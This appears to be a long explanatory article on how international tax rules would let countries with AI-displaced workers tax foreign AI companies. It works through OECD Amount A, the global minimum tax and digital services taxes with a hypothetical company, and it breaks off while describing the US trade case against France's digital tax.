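# What the global tax deal shows about sharing AI profits between countries

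## AI profits, lost jobs and the rules that decide which country may tax

International tax rules decide which governments may tax a company that earns money in more than one country. Most of these rules date from the 1920s, when a company that sold abroad usually needed a branch, a warehouse or an agent there. A company that sells artificial intelligence (AI) over the internet can serve customers on every continent from offices in one or two countries, and some of what those customers buy is work that people used to do for wages. The profit may then appear in one country while wages are lost in another, and the government that used to collect income tax on those wages may have no right to tax the profit.

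Governments have argued for more than a decade over which countries may tax the profits of search engines, online shops and social networks. More than 140 countries and territories negotiated a reform in two parts, or "pillars", through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries. Many developing countries thought the reform gave them too little, and the United Nations has since opened talks on its own treaty. These negotiations are the nearest precedent for sharing AI profits between countries, because they concern the same kind of company and the same dispute.

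### Who gains when software takes over a job

In a made-up example, a bank replaces 1,000 clerks, each paid €6,000 a year, with an AI service that costs €2m a year. The clerks lose €6m in wages, and the bank saves €4m, which it can keep as profit or pass on to customers through lower fees. If the bank and the clerks are in the same country and the AI company is abroad, only the €2m leaves the country. The government might even collect slightly more tax. It would lose €900,000 from a 15 per cent tax on wages but gain €1m from a 25 per cent tax on company profit, provided the bank keeps the €4m as profit. The clerks would benefit from that tax only if the government spent it on them.

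If the bank were in the United States and the clerks stayed where they were, working for an outsourcing firm, the €4m saving would go to an American bank and its customers. The clerks' country would lose the whole €6m, plus any margin the outsourcing firm earned, and the AI company would have made no sale there. A rule that divided profit by where customers are would count the sale as American. The Philippines is close to this second case. Outsourcing employs nearly 2 million people there and brings in about $40bn a year, more than 8 per cent of national output. Around 70 per cent of the work comes from North America, according to Hiru News.

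How much the AI company gains depends on competition. Economists call profit above what is needed to keep capital and effort in a business economic rent. If several suppliers offer equally good software, they bid the price down towards cost, and most of the gain passes to the buyers. If only one or two have a product good enough to do the clerks' work, they can charge nearly as much as the clerks earned and keep the difference between that price and their costs as rent. Plans to share AI profits are mostly aimed at this second situation.

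Workers and local firms may also gain from the technology. In one study, customer-support staff resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour with AI assistance, and the least experienced improved most. An outsourcing firm whose staff work faster can cut its prices and win contracts. Translation software has had a comparable effect on trade in goods. When eBay began translating its listings automatically, international exports through the site rose by 17.5 per cent, according to research described in Fortune (2026). Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that something similar may now be happening to labour, which is easier to trade between countries when language is not a barrier. Whether lower prices keep people in work depends on how much more service clients want at those prices, and nobody has measured that well yet.

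### The evidence from call centres

Call centres are the natural place to look for jobs lost to AI across borders, since chatbots can do much of the work and the staff often live far from the callers. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. In 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, with the steepest fall in the most recent quarter. The decline began in high-income countries.

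The data are most telling for middle-income countries. Call-centre employment there moved in step with other office work before the release of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while the rest kept growing. A general slump cannot explain the gap, but other changes could. Companies were moving customers to self-service apps in the same years, and some may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Revelio Labs claims only that the decline coincided with the rise of chatbots. It also tracked the people who left for other jobs. About half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay, and 10.8 per cent moved into the better-paid technical roles.

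In the Philippines, by contrast, contact-centre and business-process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, the economist J.C. Punongbayan reported in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The figure comes from the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines, a trade body that credited AI with helping the sector, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). The association has an interest in good news, but nothing suggests that its count is wrong.

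Both sets of figures can be right, because world employment can fall while the remaining work moves to cheaper places, and the Philippine total covers back-office work as well as telephone calls. Punongbayan adds that firms may have cut some posts while filling others, and that hiring might have been stronger without automation. The wider industry has lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to a best case of 2.14 million, which Punongbayan sees partly as a correction of over-ambitious plans. Proposals in the United States to discourage companies from sending call-centre work abroad could also be slowing hiring, and that slowdown would be easy to mistake for an effect of AI.

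Research on whole economies is no more conclusive. Punongbayan cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and a review by the International Labour Organization, which found that large-scale displacement was still limited. A Stanford study of American payrolls found weaker employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because firms hired fewer of them, but it presents this result as descriptive. Displacement by AI is therefore only partly established. Some tasks have gone, and one global occupation has shrunk at about the time AI would be expected to affect it, but no one can yet say how many jobs a particular country has lost to AI from abroad. For now, it is plausible but not well documented that there are displaced-worker countries, meaning countries that lose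 jobs to foreign AI and host no AI company of their own.

### Why the customers' country may collect nothing

Three kinds of country can have a claim on a multinational's profit. The residence country is where the company has its legal home or its management. The source country is where the income arises, for instance from a factory or a mine. The market country is where the customers are. Market countries often regard themselves as source countries too, arguing that the income arises from their buyers. Residence countries tend to answer that it arises where people did the work and investors put in the money. Much of the dispute over taxing digital companies stems from that disagreement.

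To tax a foreign company's profit, a government needs a recognised link to the company, which tax lawyers call nexus. In most treaties the link is a permanent establishment, meaning an office, a factory or some other fixed presence. According to Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, the League of Nations produced the first model treaties in 1928 to prevent two countries from taxing the same income and so encourage trade. The OECD later took over and refined the approach, and thousands of treaties between pairs of countries now rest on it. The rule is practical because an exporter with a few customers in each of fifty countries does not have to file fifty sets of accounts.

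Under a standard tax treaty, a country cannot tax the profit of an online business that has no permanent establishment there, however many users it has. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Facebook, which has some 65 million users in Bangladesh, more than a third of the population, but no office there. An AI company can be in the same position. A firm in the market country signs up on a website, pays by card and sends its requests to a data centre abroad. Its contract is with a company in the United States or a low-tax country, and none of the seller's employees ever visits the buyer's country. The government can usually still charge value-added tax on the sale, but that is a tax on the buyer's spending, and business buyers normally reclaim it.

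Staying out of tax treaties may not be enough for a country to tax foreign technology companies. Kenya has no tax treaty with the United States, so no such treaty stops it from taxing American technology companies, but Human Rights Watch reports that it still struggles to tax foreign ones effectively. Tax offices find it hard to audit companies that keep their books, staff and bank accounts abroad.

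### How a group decides where its profit appears

Even a country with nexus can tax only the profit that a group books there, and the group can influence that amount to some extent. Companies in the same group often sell to one another, and the prices they charge, called transfer prices, should usually match what independent companies would have agreed. Suppose a subsidiary in a low-tax country holds the right to sell an AI model outside the United States and pays its American parent a fee for it. If the group sets the fee €1bn lower, €1bn of profit moves from the parent to the subsidiary. If the tax rate is 21 per cent in the United States and 5 per cent in the subsidiary's country, the group saves €160m in tax.

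A tax office can compare the price of steel with what other sellers charge, but it will seldom find a comparable sale for the rights to one particular AI model. AI companies can also spread research, data processing and the ownership of intellectual property over several countries, so tax authorities cannot easily tell where the value arose, according to Lyla Latif, a tax scholar at Warwick Law School, in *Why the U.N. Must Put AI and Data on the Tax Agenda* (2024), written for the UN's negotiators. Apple is the best-known precedent. According to a column in the Indian newspaper DT Next, the company shifted much of its worldwide earnings to Irish subsidiaries, which paid as little as 0.005 per cent tax on its European profits, until the European Union ordered it to pay Ireland €13bn in back taxes.

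Transfer pricing also explains why a local office would not by itself solve the market country's problem. If an AI group opens a sales office there with running costs of €2m a year, the parent commonly reimburses those costs and adds a small margin, say 5 per cent. The office then earns €100,000, and at a 25 per cent tax rate the government collects €25,000, whether the office sells €10m of software or €500m.

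### The two pillars

The reform tackles these weaknesses separately. Pillar One would give market countries, where the customers are, a new right to tax called Amount A, even if a company has no office there. It would apply to residual profit, a rough proxy for rent, which the October 2021 agreement (OECD (2021)) defines as profit above 10 per cent of revenue. Market countries could tax a quarter of that profit. Pillar Two, the global minimum tax, leaves profit where a group books it and raises the tax on it to 15 per cent in each country. It covers groups with annual revenue above €750m. If a group pays less than 15 per cent in a country, a government may collect the difference.

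Residual profit is easy to calculate but can differ greatly from rent. If two companies each have revenue of €40bn and profit of €12bn, each has residual profit of €8bn. Suppose one has €20bn invested in the business and the other €120bn, and investors in both want a return of 10 per cent a year. The first needs €2bn of profit to provide that return, so it earns €10bn of rent. The second needs the full €12bn and earns no rent. An AI company that builds its own data centres may be more like the second, and one that rents them more like the first, but a rule based on revenue treats the two alike.

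The OECD began its project against profit-shifting in 2013 with a plan of 15 actions, and published the resulting measures in 2015. In October 2021, 136 of the 140 members of the Inclusive Framework, the OECD-run group that conducts the negotiations, agreed to the two pillars, according to the accounting firm EY. As of December 2026, the minimum tax is raising money. Ireland expects €5bn from it next year and about €3bn a year in the longer run, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Saudi Arabia will start its own version on 1 January 2027, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia announces new tax to begin on January 1, 2027* (2026). American groups won an exemption from much of the tax in January 2026. Amount A has not moved any profit between countries, and talks on it have stalled. Members of the Inclusive Framework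 asked the OECD at the end of October 2026 for a plan to continue work on the digital economy, as Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reported, but that is only a plan for more talks. The UN's negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December and are due to send final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027.

### An invented company

These rules differ so much that they are easier to compare when each is applied to the same company. The example here is a hypothetical American AI group with revenue of €40bn and profit of €12bn. It books €9bn of the profit in the United States and €3bn in Country L, where taxes are low. It sells €400m of services in Country H, where it has no staff or assets.

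| | Sales or profit there | Tax rate on profit | Profit tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | €9bn profit | 21% | €1,890m |
| Country L | €3bn profit | 5% | €150m |
| Country H | €400m sales, no profit booked | 25% | €0 |
| Whole group | €12bn profit | 17% on average | €2,040m |

These figures show the position before any reform and exclude the separate American tax on American groups' foreign earnings. Residual profit, meaning profit above 10 per cent of revenue (€4bn), is €8bn.

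Country H, the displaced-worker country, loses 20,000 jobs that paid €6,000 a year. At a 15 per cent tax on those €120m of wages, its government loses €18m a year. The net loss would be smaller, because some of the 20,000 would find other work and some local firms would make more profit and pay more tax on it. The example also omits who employed the workers. If they answered telephones for American banks, sales of the software that replaced them count as sales in the United States and add nothing to the €400m.

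If a generous rule let Country H, which accounts for 1 per cent of the group's sales, tax 1 per cent of the group's whole profit, or €120m, it would collect €30m at its own rate of 25 per cent. No treaty gives it that right, and none of the rules that governments have agreed comes close. The €30m would replace the lost wage tax and leave only €12m, far less than the €102m that the workers used to take home after tax.

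A second version of the company has the same €40bn of revenue but no profit. Many AI companies have yet to turn a taxable profit, according to the DT Next column, so this version may be the more realistic one for some years. A tax on profit then raises nothing in any of the three countries, including Country H with its right to 1 per cent of the profit. Country H's 20,000 workers have still lost €120m, and its treasury has still lost €18m.

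## Amount A: a share of profits for the countries where customers are

Ordinary tax treaties stop a country such as H from taxing a company that has no office there, so Amount A needed a new treaty to override them. The OECD published a draft, *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, in October 2023. It has never opened for signature, but its 53 articles and nine annexes set out in detail how to divide one company's profit among the countries where its customers are.

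The calculation starts with the profit in the group's consolidated accounts, which treat the parent company and its subsidiaries as a single business. Fees that one subsidiary pays another cancel out in these accounts, so the example company cannot reduce the total by booking €3bn in Country L. A quarter of the company's €8bn of residual profit, or €2bn, is divided among market countries in proportion to their shares of the group's sales. Country H has 1 per cent of the sales, so it may tax €20m of the profit. At its rate of 25 per cent, it collects €5m.

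That is a little over a quarter of the €18m a year in wage tax that H's government has lost, and a sixth of the €30m it would collect if it could tax 1 per cent of the whole profit. For any group with a margin above 10 per cent, the sum is:

tax collected = local tax rate × 25% × (group's profit margin − 10%) × local sales

At the example company's 30 per cent margin, a country can tax 5 cents of profit for each euro of local sales. At a 15 per cent margin, it could tax 1.25 cents. The formula does not include job losses, so H would collect the same €5m if nobody there had lost work. Some proposals for AI would raise the 25 per cent share, which would proportionally increase the profit a country can tax.

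### Which companies would pay

A group comes under Amount A if its revenue exceeds €20bn and its pre-tax profit exceeds 10 per cent of that revenue. Mining and oil, regulated financial services, defence and mainly domestic businesses have exemptions. If a group misses the thresholds but a division that it reports separately meets them, Amount A applies to that division alone. This could matter for AI, because a group might run a high-margin computing business alongside low-margin shops. The example company qualifies easily, but an AI company with revenue of €15bn would fall outside Amount A even if half of that revenue were profit.

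The revenue threshold would fall to €10bn if member countries judged the convention a success, but they would begin their review only seven years after the convention came into force. Negotiators first planned for Pillar One to apply from 1 January 2023, according to OECD Pillars' *Pillar One*. Even on that timetable, the lower threshold would not have taken effect before about 2031.

A company that has only recently become profitable must pass two more tests. Its margin must have exceeded 10 per cent in at least two of the previous four years, and its average margin over the current year and those four must also exceed 10 per cent. If the no-profit version of the company breaks even for four years on revenue of €40bn and then earns €12bn every year, its five-year average is 6 per cent in the first profitable year. The average reaches 12 per cent a year later, but only one of the previous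 four years was above 10 per cent. The company passes both tests in its third profitable year, when H would collect its first €5m.

Past losses lengthen the wait. A group can deduct them from later profit for up to ten years, but it cannot deduct losses made more than three years before the convention takes effect. If the company lost €10bn a year for four years before it began to earn €12bn a year, it would pass the tests in its fourth profitable year but still have €4bn of losses to deduct. H would therefore collect €2.5m that year and the full €5m from the next.

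Deducting losses is normal in a tax on profit, and ignoring them would discourage investment in risky companies. But a country where AI displaces workers could lose jobs years before it receives any Amount A revenue, because an AI company may sell its service below cost for years to win customers. A chip designer with high margins would meet the thresholds long before a loss-making developer that buys its chips.

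### Which countries could tax

A country has nexus if the group's sales there reach €1m a year, or €250,000 if the country's economy is smaller than €40bn. H, with €400m, is far above either limit. These limits are so low that almost any country could tax almost any group in scope, but a country with a very small market would collect little. If the example company sold €250,000 of services in a small economy, the government there could tax €12,500 of profit, which would raise €3,125 at a 25 per cent rate.

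The filing rules would help governments that lack the staff to audit foreign groups. A group would send one return covering every country to a single tax office, usually the one in its parent's country, and that office would pass it to the others. One company in the group would make all the payments. Kenya, for example, could rely on other countries' tax offices to check an American company's return instead of inspecting the company's books itself, and a panel would settle any remaining dispute.

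In return, a country that joined would give up any digital services tax (a tax on a technology company's local revenue) for companies of every size, including AI companies too small or not profitable enough to fall under Amount A.

### Where a sale counts

H's share depends on which sales count as sales in H. For most goods and services, the convention assigns a sale to the country of the person or firm that uses what was sold. The table applies the convention's rules to the main ways of earning money from AI.

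| What the company sells | Where the sale counts |
|---|---|
| AI service sold directly to an ordinary customer | The customer's country, usually from the billing address |
| AI service sold to a large business customer for its own use | The countries where that customer uses it |
| AI service that a distributor resells unchanged | The country where the final customer uses it |
| AI service that a software firm builds into its own product | The software firm's country, or the countries where that firm uses the service |
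| Advertisements beside a chatbot's answers | The country where the viewer is |
| Chip that goes into a phone or laptop | The country where the phone or laptop reaches its buyer |
| Chip that goes into a server for a data centre | The country where the server reaches the data-centre company |

H could collect much less tax when AI is built into other companies' products. The rule for resold services excludes services that a business buys "as an input to facilitate the provision of a different good or service". If an American software firm pays the example company for an AI model, builds it into a customer-service program and sells the program in H, the example company's sale counts as American. H could tax part of the software firm's profit instead, but only if that firm had revenue above €20bn and a margin above 10 per cent. If half of the €400m of business in H went through such products,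 H would collect €2.5m.

The same difficulty arises with outsourced work, since an American bank that replaces a call centre in H will probably use the AI service in the United States. One fallback rule does take account of where people work. It covers a customer that pays the group more than €100m a year, or more than €20m if it is among the group's 200 largest customers. If there is no reliable evidence of where such a customer uses the service, the group divides the sale among countries according to where multinationals from the customer's home country employ their staff.

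For an American bank, the relevant figures would cover the staff of all American multinationals. People in H who work for American groups would therefore bring H a little of the bank's payment. Staff of a locally owned outsourcing firm would bring it nothing, because no American group employs them. If an American group replaced its own staff in H with software, H's share of the headcount would shrink, and so would its share of the sale.

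For the first three years a group could avoid most of these questions by dividing its sales of general services among countries in proportion to their economic output. If H had 0.4 per cent of world output, the group would treat €160m of its sales as H's, and H would collect €2m. This shortcut would help a country whose people use AI mostly through American software and hurt one that buys a lot of it directly.

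The convention has no special category for data-centre equipment, so chips follow the rules for goods. Revenue from a chip in a phone is assigned to the country where the buyer receives the phone. A server usually stays in the data centre that bought it, so on a natural reading revenue from its chips is assigned to the country where the data centre is. People in H may use an AI service that runs on those chips, but the chips give H no claim on the designer's profit unless the data centre is in H. If competition among AI developers pushes their prices down while one chip designer faces few rivals, most of the rent will end up with the chip designer. Amount A would then send most of the shared profit to countries that host data centres, and few of the countries where workers are displaced host many.

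### When a country already taxes the company

If a country already taxes a group's local subsidiary, the convention can reduce the country's share of the pool to avoid counting the same profit twice. The reduction applies only if the group's profit in the country is at least €50m. According to the OECD's accompanying overview (2023), this threshold should protect most developing countries from any reduction.

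Suppose a larger market country accounts for €4bn of the example company's sales, and the local subsidiary reports a profit of €300m. The country's share of the pool is €200m. Profit up to 3 per cent of local sales, or €120m, counts as ordinary, and this allowance is higher if the group has a lot of staff and assets there. The remaining €180m is excess profit. In most countries the group subtracts 35 per cent of the excess from the country's share, which leaves €137m to tax. In poorer countries it subtracts 25 per cent. If the group has few staff and assets in the country relative to its sales, it subtracts 90 per cent whatever the country's income, which leaves only €38m. The 90 per cent rate would probably apply to an AI company that sells through a small local office.

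Withholding taxes, which a customer deducts from a payment to a foreign company and passes to its own government, can also reduce a country's share. The convention converts the tax into an equivalent amount of profit and adds it to the local total, which can push the country over the €50m limit. If the group has no physical presence in the country, 60 per cent of the converted amount counts as ordinary profit and is excluded. In the example, Country H has no local profit and no withholding tax, so it keeps its full €20m.

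### Who gives up tax

Some other country must stop taxing the €2bn in the pool, or the group would pay tax on it twice. The convention determines which country by comparing the group's profit in each one with its payroll and depreciation (the wear and tear of its assets) there. Countries where profit is very high relative to these costs give up tax first.

Suppose the example company spends €12bn a year on staff and depreciation, including only €100m in Country L. Its profit in L is 30 times its spending there, while the whole group's profit equals its spending. Under the convention's order of priority, L would have to give relief for the entire €2bn, and the United States would give up nothing. If L gave relief by deducting H's €20m from the profit it taxes, L would lose €1m of tax. H would gain €5m, so the company would pay €4m more.

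This design puts most of the cost on tax havens, but it also lets them weaken market countries' taxing rights by staying out of the convention. A country that had not joined would have no duty to give relief. To prevent double taxation, the convention then reduces the market country's taxing right by the same amount if the two countries have a tax treaty of the usual kind. In the example, L bears the whole €2bn. If L stayed out and had a treaty with H, H could tax nothing. For the first two years after the convention came into force, H would lose its right even without a treaty. This result depends on L's small payroll. If the group's profit were spread more evenly, H would keep part of its share.

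### How much tax it would raise

The OECD's economists applied the draft rules to data for 2017 to 2021 (O’Reilly, Hanappi and colleagues, 2023; summarised in OECD, 2023). In 2021, 106 groups would have met the thresholds, and the pool would have held $204.6bn of profit. That is about $1.9bn a group, close to the example company's €2bn. Governments together would have collected between $17.4bn and $31.7bn more tax that year. The five-year average was lower, between $9.8bn and $22.6bn, because the biggest companies earned much more in 2021 than in the earlier years.

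The extra tax is much smaller than the pool because other countries already tax most of the profit. Each dollar in the pool would have raised between 8.5 and 15.5 cents. About 70 per cent of the taxing rights would have come from investment hubs, which the OECD defines as places where inward foreign investment exceeds 150 per cent of national output. The 15 per cent minimum tax has since reduced the possible gain from hubs that have adopted it. Moving a dollar of profit to a country with a 25 per cent rate raises 10 cents if the profit was previously taxed at 15 per cent, compared with 20 cents if it was taxed at 5 per cent.

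Most countries would gain, and low-income countries would gain most relative to the corporate tax they collect now. This comparison makes their gains look somewhat larger than they are. A small sum can be a large percentage where a government collects little corporate tax, and the OECD's figure for each income group is a simple average, so the smallest country counts as much as the largest.

The estimates rest on some rough assumptions. For 2019 to 2021, the economists assumed that profit, sales, payroll and assets were divided between countries as they were in 2018. They left out withholding taxes because they lacked the data, so they may have overstated the gains of large developing countries that use them. The size of the pool is probably the most reliable estimate, since it depends mainly on the accounts of about a hundred large companies.

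A country with 0.4 per cent of the 106 groups' sales could have taxed about $820m of profit in 2021. At a 25 per cent rate, it would have collected about $205m before any reduction for local profit, far more than the €5m that H gets from a single AI company. Most of the $205m would have come from companies that had nothing to do with lost jobs in H. About half of the pool would have come from large digital companies, including electronics manufacturers and internet businesses, according to an earlier OECD estimate in International Tax Review's *Two-pillar solution will lead to more tax revenues, says OECD*.

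### Why it never took effect

When the OECD published the text, Amount A was already more than nine months past its planned start date. EY's *OECD releases Multilateral Convention to implement Pillar One Amount A* (2023) noted that the draft was not open for signature and that it recorded some governments' objections. Brazil, Colombia and India put theirs in footnotes. All three objected to the 3 per cent allowance for ordinary profit, the rule that leads to the 90 per cent reduction, and the treatment of withholding taxes. Brazil and Colombia also objected to the definition of a lower-income country, which excludes both from the 25 per cent rate. India objected to a rule on the starting date and to a ban on leaving within the first five years.

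Most of these objections concern the amount a country loses because it already taxes the company. That mattered more to Brazil and India than to a small economy, because large groups are more likely to have subsidiaries with profits above €50m in those two countries. The footnotes had no legal force, and the convention forbids reservations, which let a country sign a treaty while opting out of some clauses. A government that disliked the rule on withholding taxes therefore had to get it changed before the text was final, accept it or stay out.

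A wider obstacle was the condition for the convention to come into force. At least 30 countries had to ratify it, and together they needed 600 points from a list at the end of the text. The points roughly follow the number of covered groups with headquarters in each country. The list adds up to 999, as follows:

| Country or territory | Points |
|---|---|
| United States | 486 |
| China | 94 |
| Hong Kong | 88 |
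| France | 56 |
| United Kingdom | 49 |
| Japan | 47 |
| Germany | 45 |
| Switzerland | 34 |
| Eleven-point to 21-point countries (Ireland, India, the Netherlands, Spain, South Korea) | 77 |
| Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Mexico, Saudi Arabia | 23 |
| All others | 0 |

The convention could not take effect unless the United States ratified it, because all other countries together have 513 points. No other country could have blocked it alone. Even with Hong Kong's points added to its own, China would have needed at least five more countries to do so. The Philippines, Kenya and Bangladesh have no points, so their support would have counted only towards the 30 ratifications.

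The threshold existed because countries with many large headquarters would have to give relief from double taxation on some of the profit, and the new right would work badly if they stayed outside. But the threshold also gave the United States control at later stages. After enough countries had ratified, they still had to agree a starting date, which again needed 600 points. Any member could leave after five years, and the whole convention would end if a departure took the remaining members below 550 points, as an American withdrawal alone would have done.

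Under the US Constitution, a treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. With all 100 voting, 34 senators could have stopped a tax rule that more than 140 countries had spent years negotiating. Other governments therefore had a reason to hesitate too, since their parliaments might spend months approving a treaty that the Senate could then block.

The Inclusive Framework hoped to hold a signing ceremony by the end of June 2024, nearly three years after the October 2021 agreement, but missed that date. Members were still arguing about issues including Amount B, a companion rule on pricing routine sales and marketing work.

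### The new talks in 2026

Governments did not return to the text immediately, but the outcome statement of an Inclusive Framework meeting in April 2025 recorded members' interest in resuming discussions, according to EY (2026). IBFD's *OECD Issues Tax Report to G20 Finance Ministers, Central Bank Governors* reported that the framework's steering group later expressed a shared wish to keep discussing how to tax the digital economy. In April 2026, Kurt Van Dender, who heads the OECD's tax policy and statistics division, told a conference in Rome that countries were showing more interest in such talks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says* (2026).

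The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven rich economies that includes the United States, took this up in May. They expected the OECD to deliver a progress report by the end of the year, and governments to reach a common view by then of the problems that the digital economy creates for international tax rules, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). RegFollower (2026) noted that their communiqué also endorsed the exemption that American corporate groups had won from much of the minimum tax.

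A shared understanding of the problem is a modest aim for governments that had already agreed on a formula in 2021. But it may be more realistic, because the United States can discuss the problem without committing to Amount A or any other way of sharing profit. The OECD also has to draw up the plan for further work that members requested on 30 October. Any new rule that followed Amount A's route would still need an agreed text, signatures and ratification by national parliaments.

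## Digital services taxes and the American tariff threat

A government that does not want to wait for a treaty can tax foreign technology companies under its own law. The usual method is a digital services tax, which takes a small percentage of the revenue a large digital company earns from users in the country. The company owes the tax even if it has no office there, and usually even if it makes a loss. France's parliament passed a digital services tax in 2019, within five months of the government's proposal. By June 2026 more than a dozen countries had such taxes, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Many governments called them stopgaps until Pillar One took effect, and countries that joined the 2023 convention would have given them up.

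### What the taxes cover

Nigeria and Kenya tax foreign digital companies differently from France and the United Kingdom, as the table shows. The Kenyan entry gives the rules as of 2025.

| Country | What it taxes | Rate | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Revenue from platforms that connect users, targeted advertising and sales of user data | 3% | €750m worldwide and €25m in France |
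| United Kingdom | Revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces | 2% | £500m worldwide and £25m in the UK |
| Kenya | Profit, presumed to be 10% of local turnover | 30%, or 3% of turnover | None |
| Nigeria | Profit, often presumed to be 20% of local turnover | 30%, or 6% of turnover | ₦25m of local turnover (less than €25,000) |

The French and British taxes apply to revenue, so they need neither a permanent establishment nor a treaty. Tax treaties mainly restrict taxes on income, and governments argue that a tax on revenue falls outside them, though some tax lawyers disagree. American companies also dislike the taxes because they can only deduct them as a business expense, whereas the United States often lets them subtract foreign income taxes directly from their American tax bill.

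Nigeria and Kenya kept their income taxes but changed the definition of nexus, the connection that lets a country tax a foreign company. A foreign company with enough digital sales to local customers has a "significant economic presence", and the government can tax its profit from those sales. Tax officials can rarely see the company's costs, so they presume a profit margin. Kenya adopted this method at the end of 2024, replacing its 1.5 per cent digital services tax.

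A tax of this kind is a tax on income, so a tax treaty can block it. Neither Kenya nor Nigeria has a tax treaty with the United States, so American sellers are not protected there. A group could get that protection by selling through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with Kenya. The example company could route its sales to H through Country L if L had a treaty with H.

### Collecting from a company that is not there

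A revenue tax is easier to check than a profit tax because officials need to know only the company's local sales, not its costs or the prices its subsidiaries charge one another. In the UK, each group files a single return a year. The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) found no avoidance or fraud in the tax's first five years. Officials had drawn up plans for pursuing uncooperative companies with no British office, but have never needed those plans because groups have promptly paid all the tax that officials identified as due.

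The tax raised £380m in 2021-22, almost 40 per cent more than the Treasury had forecast, and £808m in 2024-25. Setting it up cost the tax authority £6.3m. Receipts reached £944m in 2025-26, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). The government's fiscal watchdog expects £1.4bn in 2030-31, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (2025).

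This record may not apply to a small country. Google and Amazon have staff, property and many customers in the UK, so they would risk a lot by refusing to pay. An AI company that earns 1 per cent of its revenue in Country H might take that risk.

Governments with less leverage can collect the tax from whoever sends the money abroad. India required local businesses to deduct 6 per cent from their payments for foreign online advertising and hand it to the tax office. Pakistan went further in 2025 with a 5 per cent tax that banks, payment firms and couriers had to deduct when people bought from foreign online sellers. It exempted those sellers within about a month, while it was negotiating a trade deal with the United States. Withholding works without the seller's help, but it applies to sellers of any size unless the payment firm has a list of the companies that owe the tax.

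### Whether AI sales count

An AI subscription does not fit easily into either European tax. The British tax covers three kinds of service, and a company that charges businesses for access to a model provides none of them, though officials could argue that a chatbot that searches the web is a search engine. The French tax covers platforms where users deal with one another, but a chatbot's users deal only with the software. France could probably tax ads that a chatbot targets using people's data.

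Campaigners also read the British law as excluding AI. In September 2026 the heads of more than 20 organisations wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urging the government to extend the tax to AI companies so that British workers would get some of the value of AI. Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026) gives the text of the letter.

The African rules are broader than the French law. Nigeria's cover services that a company provides through a digital platform, and Kenya's cover business over the internet generally. Both descriptions fit AI subscriptions and model access, so a country with displaced workers that wanted to tax AI would do better to copy them than the French law.

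### What Country H would collect

If all €400m of the example company's sales in H were subscriptions and model access, a 3 per cent tax that covered them would raise €12m, two-thirds of the wage tax that H has lost.

| Rule in Country H | Company earns €12bn | Company earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| French law as written | €0 | €0 |
| 3% tax on all digital sales | €12m | €12m |
| British tax, extended to AI | €7.4m | €0 |
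| Kenyan method | €12m | €12m |
| Nigerian method | €24m | €24m |
| Amount A, for comparison | €5m | €0 |

The British figure is lower because the rate is 2 per cent and the first £25m of local revenue is exempt. It falls to zero in the no-profit version because the UK reduces the charge for any service whose UK operating margin is below 2.5 per cent. As with Amount A, H would collect nothing from an AI company that was still selling below cost.

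At H's 25 per cent tax rate, a 3 per cent revenue tax raises more than Amount A unless the company's margin is above 58 per cent. The tax takes a tenth of the profit on sales in H from a company with a 30 per cent margin, but 60 per cent from one with a 5 per cent margin, which could persuade a smaller supplier to leave. Thresholds based on worldwide revenue exempt small companies but not large ones with thin margins.

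Nor does the tax reach software that foreign clients buy at home to replace outsourced work in H.

### Who bears the cost

Companies can recover some or all of the tax by raising prices. After the British tax began in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for sellers in the UK by 2 per cent, and Google added 2 per cent to the bill for advertisements shown there. The Treasury acknowledges in its review that some groups have passed on part of the cost. It found no sign of serious damage to online advertising, on which companies spent more than £35bn in 2024, but the market's growth is weak evidence of who pays the tax.

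The surcharges do not settle who bears the tax, because Google sells most advertisements by auction, and an advertiser that expects to pay 2 per cent extra can bid 2 per cent less. Taj, a French firm in the Deloitte network, projected in 2019, before the French tax took effect, that consumers would bear 55 per cent of it, businesses that use the platforms 40 per cent and the large internet companies only 5 per cent. A technology lobby commissioned the study.

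How much of a digital services tax AI customers bear depends largely on the cost of serving each customer and on competition. Suppose a subscription costs €10 a month to provide, and demand falls in a straight line until nobody buys at €20. A monopolist would charge €15. With a 3 per cent tax it would charge about €15.15 and owe 45 cents, so customers would bear roughly a third of the tax. If the service cost almost nothing to run, the monopolist would barely change its price, because the price that earned the most revenue before the tax would still do so after it. If competition had pushed the price down to €10, sellers would have to charge about €10.31, and customers would bear the whole tax.

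In the monopoly case, about €8m of H's €12m would come from the foreign company. In the competitive case, all of it would come from H's own firms and households, so the country as a whole would gain nothing from abroad. Its government could still use the money to help displaced workers, but it could do the same with an ordinary sales tax.

### The case against France

The United States opened a trade investigation into the French tax in July 2019, the day before parliament gave it final approval. It used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president's trade office penalise foreign practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. In December the office concluded that the tax discriminated against American companies, and proposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on about $2.4bn of French goods, including champagne and handbags.

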